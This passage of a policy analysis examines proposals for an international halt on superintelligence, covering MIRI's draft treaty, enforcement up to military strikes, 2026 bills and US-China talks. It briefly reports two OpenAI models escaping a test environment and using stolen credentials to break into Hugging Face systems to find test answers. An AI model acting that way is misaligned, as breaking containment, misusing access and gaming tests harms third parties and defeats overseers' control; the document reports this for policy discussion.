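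Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course endangers freedom far more, because if a company built an ASI that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse.

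This is a good reply to anyone who expects ASI soon. It is much less persuasive to someone who thinks ASI is distant or impossible, because they would have to accept surveillance to prevent a tyranny they don't expect. The draft also gives little detail on the safeguards. It protects whistleblowers and confidential information, but leaves the penalties for forbidden research to each government. A footnote suggests that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. A government that already persecutes scientists would gain an internationally approved reason to watch them.

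### When the researcher is an AI

Interviews and employment records are useful only if people do the research. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement on this trend. Its signatories, who include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, say the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, but they also see the evidence of it before outsiders do.

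MIRI designed its agreement to take effect before AI models can substantially automate AI development. After that point, Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, inference would need controls too, because a model could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for the limits on hardware. It could do this in a declared data centre that was officially just serving customers. Inspectors would then have to distinguish requests for ordinary programming help from requests that lead to better training methods.

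AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues do not know how comprehensive this monitoring is and warn that checking inference might become impossible as models improve. If inspectors could not recognise AI research in progress, owners would have to switch off the chips that run today's AI services.

The draft would still slow automated research considerably. Sixteen unregistered chips can run only a limited number of copies of a model, and testing new algorithms also takes computation. Running a large team of AI systems as researchers would require a large cluster, which inspectors would know about. But the draft can no longer both let people use existing models freely and ensure that this use doesn't help anyone towards ASI. To prevent such help, inspectors would have to read much of what people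 ask their AI systems, or governments would have to withdraw the most capable ones.

### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members, and possibly its only ones, would be the United States and China. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical agency. The agency's director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the limits on research. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them.

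MIRI earlier favoured a much broader body. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the council fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. This council takes most decisions by majority. Scher and colleagues chose a smaller council because it can change the rules faster. In their proposal, other members may recommend amendments, but the two governments need not adopt them. An amendment takes effect for everyone once both governments agree.

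According to Scher and colleagues, the double veto protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. It also prevents either government from tightening the rules by itself. Fixed thresholds become less restrictive as algorithms improve, so a deadlock in the Council would in effect loosen the limit.

The veto causes more trouble when the suspect is the United States or China. Any member state can request a challenge inspection, for which the host country must open a site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The same rule would let it block a finding that it had broken the agreement. To address this, MIRI proposes that both countries run their own intelligence efforts and have full access to everything the agency learns. If one caught the other cheating,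 it would have to act outside the Council.

### From sanctions to military force

Enforcement would begin with trade restrictions. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, and could stop them from renting chips remotely. Members could keep using chips under supervision, which is the main reward for signing. A member under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

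Article XII allows any member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build ASI to take "Protective Actions", whether or not the target has signed the treaty. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Members must first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. A member taking such action must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

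These conditions are stricter than those that usually govern such attacks, but they have large gaps. Article II presumes that anyone who develops AI above the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI. A run slightly over 10^24 FLOP could therefore be grounds for military action, even if the resulting model were harmless. The Council also reviews each action only afterwards and by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate would not bind a country that never signed.

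MIRI argues that states frightened of ASI might attack anyway, and that it is safer to give them alternatives and rules beforehand. A related argument in AI Frontiers, an online publication about AI policy, is that even a country's allies would have good reason to be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. All three show that states do attack weapons programmes. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the target were China, Russia or the United States.

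### The airstrike passage

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky considered what to do if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. He wrote that governments should fear a shooting war less than a broken moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

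He was asking states to accept the risk that an airstrike might escalate, not to use nuclear weapons first. Many readers were still appalled. Vice, in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own policy would start a nuclear war. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article pointed out that he was proposing attacks on countries that had never agreed to the ban. Another thought that a treaty with strong enforcement was plausibly necessary, but warned against using this to justify other extreme ideas.

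In his clarification, Yudkowsky wrote that politics rests on force and that a writer who proposes a law should admit this. The treaty sketch accompanying his 2025 book with Soares still describes a single ASI built outside the treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the article thought the dispute came down to probabilities. Nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk from AI were about 1%, and nearly everyone would support them if it were 50% or more. MIRI's 10% falls awkwardly between the two, and it refers to the development of ASI in general. The chance that one particular data centre would produce ASI could be far smaller, while every attack on a nuclear-armed state risks war. To justify a strike, a government would need evidence about that data centre, not just a general estimate of the danger from AI.

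MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the use of force in less alarming terms by comparing the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals. Churchill sided with Stalin against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Such coalitions set out to defeat a threat rather than deter it, as NATO does. MIRI thinks deterrence would fail with superintelligent AI because some powerful people believe they can win the race to build it, so the coalition has to make unsafe development impossible for everyone, including its own leading members.

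This explains why rivals might cooperate and make large sacrifices, but it does not make military action any safer than in Yudkowsky's version. MIRI admits that critics could call the threat unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat. The historical allies could see an enemy army, whereas members of an AI coalition would mostly watch one another for violations, which resembles arms control more than war.

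### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once four things are in place:

- a field of alignment research that has successfully solved problems for years
- a consensus that methods for aligning ASI work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop more advanced AI

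Governments could add their own conditions, such as ones on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments could always end it sooner.

A country that wanted to leave before then would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be open to attack under Article XII, so the ban would in effect still bind it. MIRI favors this because one departure could restart the race.

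Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties it examined specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the treaty should lapse. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied country may leave. Finke judges possible conditions for ending a halt mainly by whether they reflect the actual danger, and then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can verify them and whether they have a precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research is the best indicator of that, but it is hard to define.

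A test that Finke describes shows how hard it is to define when a treaty should relax its limits. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful outputs, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

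Finke therefore recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions:

| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited | Five years |
| Who sets the terms for going on | The United States and China, by consensus | A new organisation proposes them and the members agree |
| If they cannot agree | The halt continues | Members may agree to two more years; otherwise the agreement ends |
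| Notice for withdrawal | Twelve months | Four months |

The four months match the shortest construction time for a frontier data centre so far. Finke wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

The third row matters most. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire, and companies could prepare for that date. Under MIRI's plan, a government could keep the halt in place forever for any reason, including to hold back a rival. Finke's version would be easier to sign, but it protects people only if alignment can be solved quickly or if governments are still worried after five years.

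Critics who would rather slow development and have AI help with alignment argue that this research needs strong models as well as time. Researchers need the models to study and to use as assistants, and a long halt would deprive them of both uses. These critics add that a halt might collapse before the research is finished, since governments could change their minds several times in thirty years. They therefore think the MIRI draft lists conditions for ending the halt without providing a good way to meet them.

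Scher and colleagues doubt that an AI could be both strong enough to help and weak enough to be safe. They also argue that people would first have to align the AIs doing the research, or find a way to get useful work out of them while they were misaligned. They concede that the plan might work with far more caution than companies show today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. They could add that their draft lets the agency exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, so some research on stronger models could continue.

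The critics nevertheless have a point about how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues believe that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in very capable systems. If so, years of success with models trained on less than 10^24 FLOP would not show that the same methods work on much stronger ones. Someone would have to approve a more powerful model before the evidence was complete, perhaps in small steps through the monitored global project. The two plans would then be much alike, except that MIRI's draft would require both the United States and China to consent to each step.

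## Whether governments would agree

A worldwide halt needs the consent of the United States and China, and neither government has proposed one. PauseAI hopes protests and lobbying will change this and lead to a summit where governments negotiate a treaty. Under MIRI's more gradual plan, governments would start with confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement.

PauseAI also wants individual countries to act before there is a treaty. The United States could start, or even California alone, since nearly all the leading companies are there. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69% of Americans supported a pause. It recommends two laws that would slow development in the meantime: a ban on training with copyrighted material, and liability for developers when somebody commits a crime with their systems.

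PauseAI wants the treaty to come quickly, through a process that no single country can veto. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it. A hundred governments could adopt one over American objections and still stop very little frontier training, unless they included the few that supply chipmaking machines. PauseAI itself gives priority to the United States and China, followed by the European Union, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

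MIRI's staged approach suits two rivals who distrust each other, because the early steps require only small concessions and let each side see whether the other keeps its word. But the stages take time, and MIRI wants the agreement in force before AI can automate AI research.

### What lawmakers and AI staff asked for in 2026

The campaigns have so far produced bills but no laws. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, had drafted it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban AI that can seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. It would also restrict the precursors of such systems, create new criminal offences, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.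 If passed, it would stop work only in Britain, and private member's bills like this one very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time.

The American counterpart came in the same month from Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose four main things:

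- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. Individuals who try could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".
- All advanced AI development pauses until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models.
- The agency monitors frontier systems for dangerous abilities and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence.
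- The United States pursues international agreements, and uses export controls, to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, but its wider pause is not a halt in MIRI's sense, because it ends once the agency has its rules. The ban could be much stricter than it first appears, because the bill's definition of superintelligence covers more than AI able to disempower humanity, which is close to MIRI's legal definition. It also includes AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Taken literally, the ban could therefore cover a product already on the market. The bill is unlikely to pass, since Republicans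 controlled Congress when Sanders announced it and the Trump administration favoured faster AI development.

Staff at AI companies had asked for something more modest in July. More than 1,200 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of a pause, but as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause".

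The July statement came after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. By the autumn, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had gone further and called for slower frontier development, as Salib and Simon Goldstein noted in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026).

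None of this has stopped a training run, because a company can sincerely want a slowdown that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. But it does weaken the argument that the whole industry would fight any limit. The signatories also want largely the same tools that MIRI's plan needs, since both plans depend on checking what other developers are doing.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China is further from the campaigners' demands than its name suggests, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, a 2026 ChinaTechNews article, quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, and in its account China calls the talks an AI dialogue.

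At a summit in Beijing in May, the US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping formally set up the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

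The next session was due by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The session had not taken place by 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the session has taken place since.

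Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but its account mentions no specific mechanism (summarised in EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

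The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

None of these agreements limits training, chips or research, and none lets one country inspect the other. Trump has also said he does not want such limits. The day before the White House published the September agreement, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*.

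An optimist could still see the alert channel and the exchange of testing methods as the first of MIRI's stages. Rivals build confidence through easy steps like these, and two years earlier few would have expected a Trump administration to take them. But such steps lead to a halt only if governments want to go further. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unresolved issue.

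### Would rivals cheat or race ahead?

Before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem. Bessent expressed the American view in November, saying that US laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Advocates of a halt accept much of this. MIRI estimated in 2025 that an American halt alone would gain only about six months, which is one reason advocates demand inspections. Scholefield and colleagues cite research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. MIRI's draft partly meets both conditions, because countries that don't join would lose their supply of AI chips.

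The fear of cheating is therefore a strong argument against a halt based on promises, but a weaker one against a halt with inspections. Even with inspections, it remains a strong argument in the case of small secret projects, which inspectors could easily miss. Distrust can also be a reason to talk. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would give the US government valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read those remarks, which may make them less willing to accept inspections.

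### Would China accept second place?

Salib and Goldstein object that China will not sign a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

This is a problem for any agreement that preserves the current ranking in AI. If everyone slowed down proportionally, American companies would still reach superintelligence first, just later. Under MIRI's halt, nobody would reach it, and China and the United States would have the same veto over resuming development. China, which is behind, should find that more appealing than a slowdown. But the United States would keep its better models and larger stock of advanced chips, so China would still be accepting a disadvantage, possibly for decades.

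American pressure might also work less well than Salib and Goldstein hope. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The best chip China may buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few because it is building up its own industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If so, the threat is still serious, but it weakens with every year of Chinese progress. The threat could also convince Beijing that a treaty is just another way to hold China back.

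### Would a treaty come too late?

Arms-control diplomacy gives little reason to expect a quick agreement. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that, after 13 years of discussion at the United Nations, governments had agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but had not decided whether the rules would be binding. PauseAI models its proposed agency on the IAEA, whose statute was approved in 1956 and whose mandate was expanded by the Non-Proliferation Treaty 12 years later, in 1968. Another 12 years from now would be 2038, well after the median dates of 2028 to 2033 that MIRI cites for the automation of AI research.

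Some researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues conclude that governments should settle for voluntary standards and declarations for now. Others prefer a framework convention, in which countries accept general duties first and fill in the details through later protocols, as they did on climate change. Countries would sign this sooner, but a general duty to prevent superintelligence would not stop any development until a later protocol set FLOP limits.

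PauseAI proposes a process in which no government has a veto. By contrast, the talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold them up for years. MIRI's proposal needs only two governments at the start. They could move fast if both were frightened, and it's hard to see what else would make them. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, and therefore want companies to report incidents. The Hugging Face break-in gives this suspicion some support, since it caused widespread alarm and preceded both the July statement and the Sanders bill, but it has not changed Trump's mind about global rules.

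### Is too much money at stake?

In Shenzhen, Trump said he did not want to do anything to "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". Advocates of a treaty reply that people could keep using existing models and many specialised systems. This is a fair answer for users but a weaker one for investors, who have paid for the models that companies would no longer be allowed to build.

Governments sometimes put security before AI companies' profits. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions, which Nolan describes as having few rules and little transparency, cost the two companies some weeks of sales. A halt would deprive every company of its next generation of products, with no set end date. Governments would have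 to be much more convinced of the danger to accept that.

### Is a ban premature?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, considers a ban premature. He has long argued that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that nobody can sensibly regulate a machine before knowing how it will work.

The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. Senior people at the leading companies now say that they may be close to automating AI research, and models have escaped a test environment and attacked another company without being told to. LeCun could still be right that superintelligence needs some further invention. MIRI replies that nobody will know in advance when that invention will arrive, so a ban that waits for it will be late. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to give up years of useful progress for an unnecessary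 halt or to risk a fatal delay.

### Less demanding agreements

People who share some of these doubts have proposed agreements that governments might accept sooner. Two of them would keep development going under supervision:

| | What starts the restriction | Who may still build stronger general AI |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | The agreement takes effect | Nobody, until the United States and China both consent |
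| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk | Developers whose models pass |
| Verified slowdown | The United States and China agree on it | Several companies in several countries, slowly and openly |

The Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues work out in detail. Public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and repeatedly test each model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. States would have to pause any model the institutes judged too dangerous. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and they would not exempt an international laboratory. Accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management.

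A government could sign the treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose without giving up anything immediately. The treaty also builds on existing practice, since the British and American AI safety institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. China had no official institute when the proposal was written, but five Chinese bodies together did similar work. Governments have also accepted compute thresholds before, though far looser ones than MIRI's. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order only required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's Strict Threshold.

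Supporters of a halt think this is too weak because it depends on tests that nobody has. The British institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The proposal is also ambiguous about what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but require a pause only if the institutes find that it does. The treaty could become a halt in practice if doubt were enough to stop a model, but most frontier models would probably go ahead if the institutes had to demonstrate the danger. Even a successful pause would apply to only one model, while other developers carried on and algorithms kept improving.

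The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, proposed the verified slowdown. It aims to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a deal between all the major powers, as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports. Thomas Larsen, one of the proposal's six authors, wants the most dangerous stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their safety work. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that governments may not listen, but thinks it "still good to recommend what would actually be good".

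Governments might find this plan easier to sign because nobody has to renounce superintelligence. Spreading the work over several countries would also partly address China's fear of coming second. For those who want a halt, the plan's weakness is that it still ends in superintelligence. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe would take thirty years, or until about 2053. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, a plan built around that date will pressure governments to go ahead anyway.

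A slowdown may also be harder to enforce than a halt. To enforce a halt, inspectors only have to detect training above a low limit. Under a slowdown, companies would legally keep large clusters and train ever stronger models on them, and inspectors would have to judge whether each step was small enough. A company that decided to break the agreement would already have the chips, the staff and a nearly finished model.
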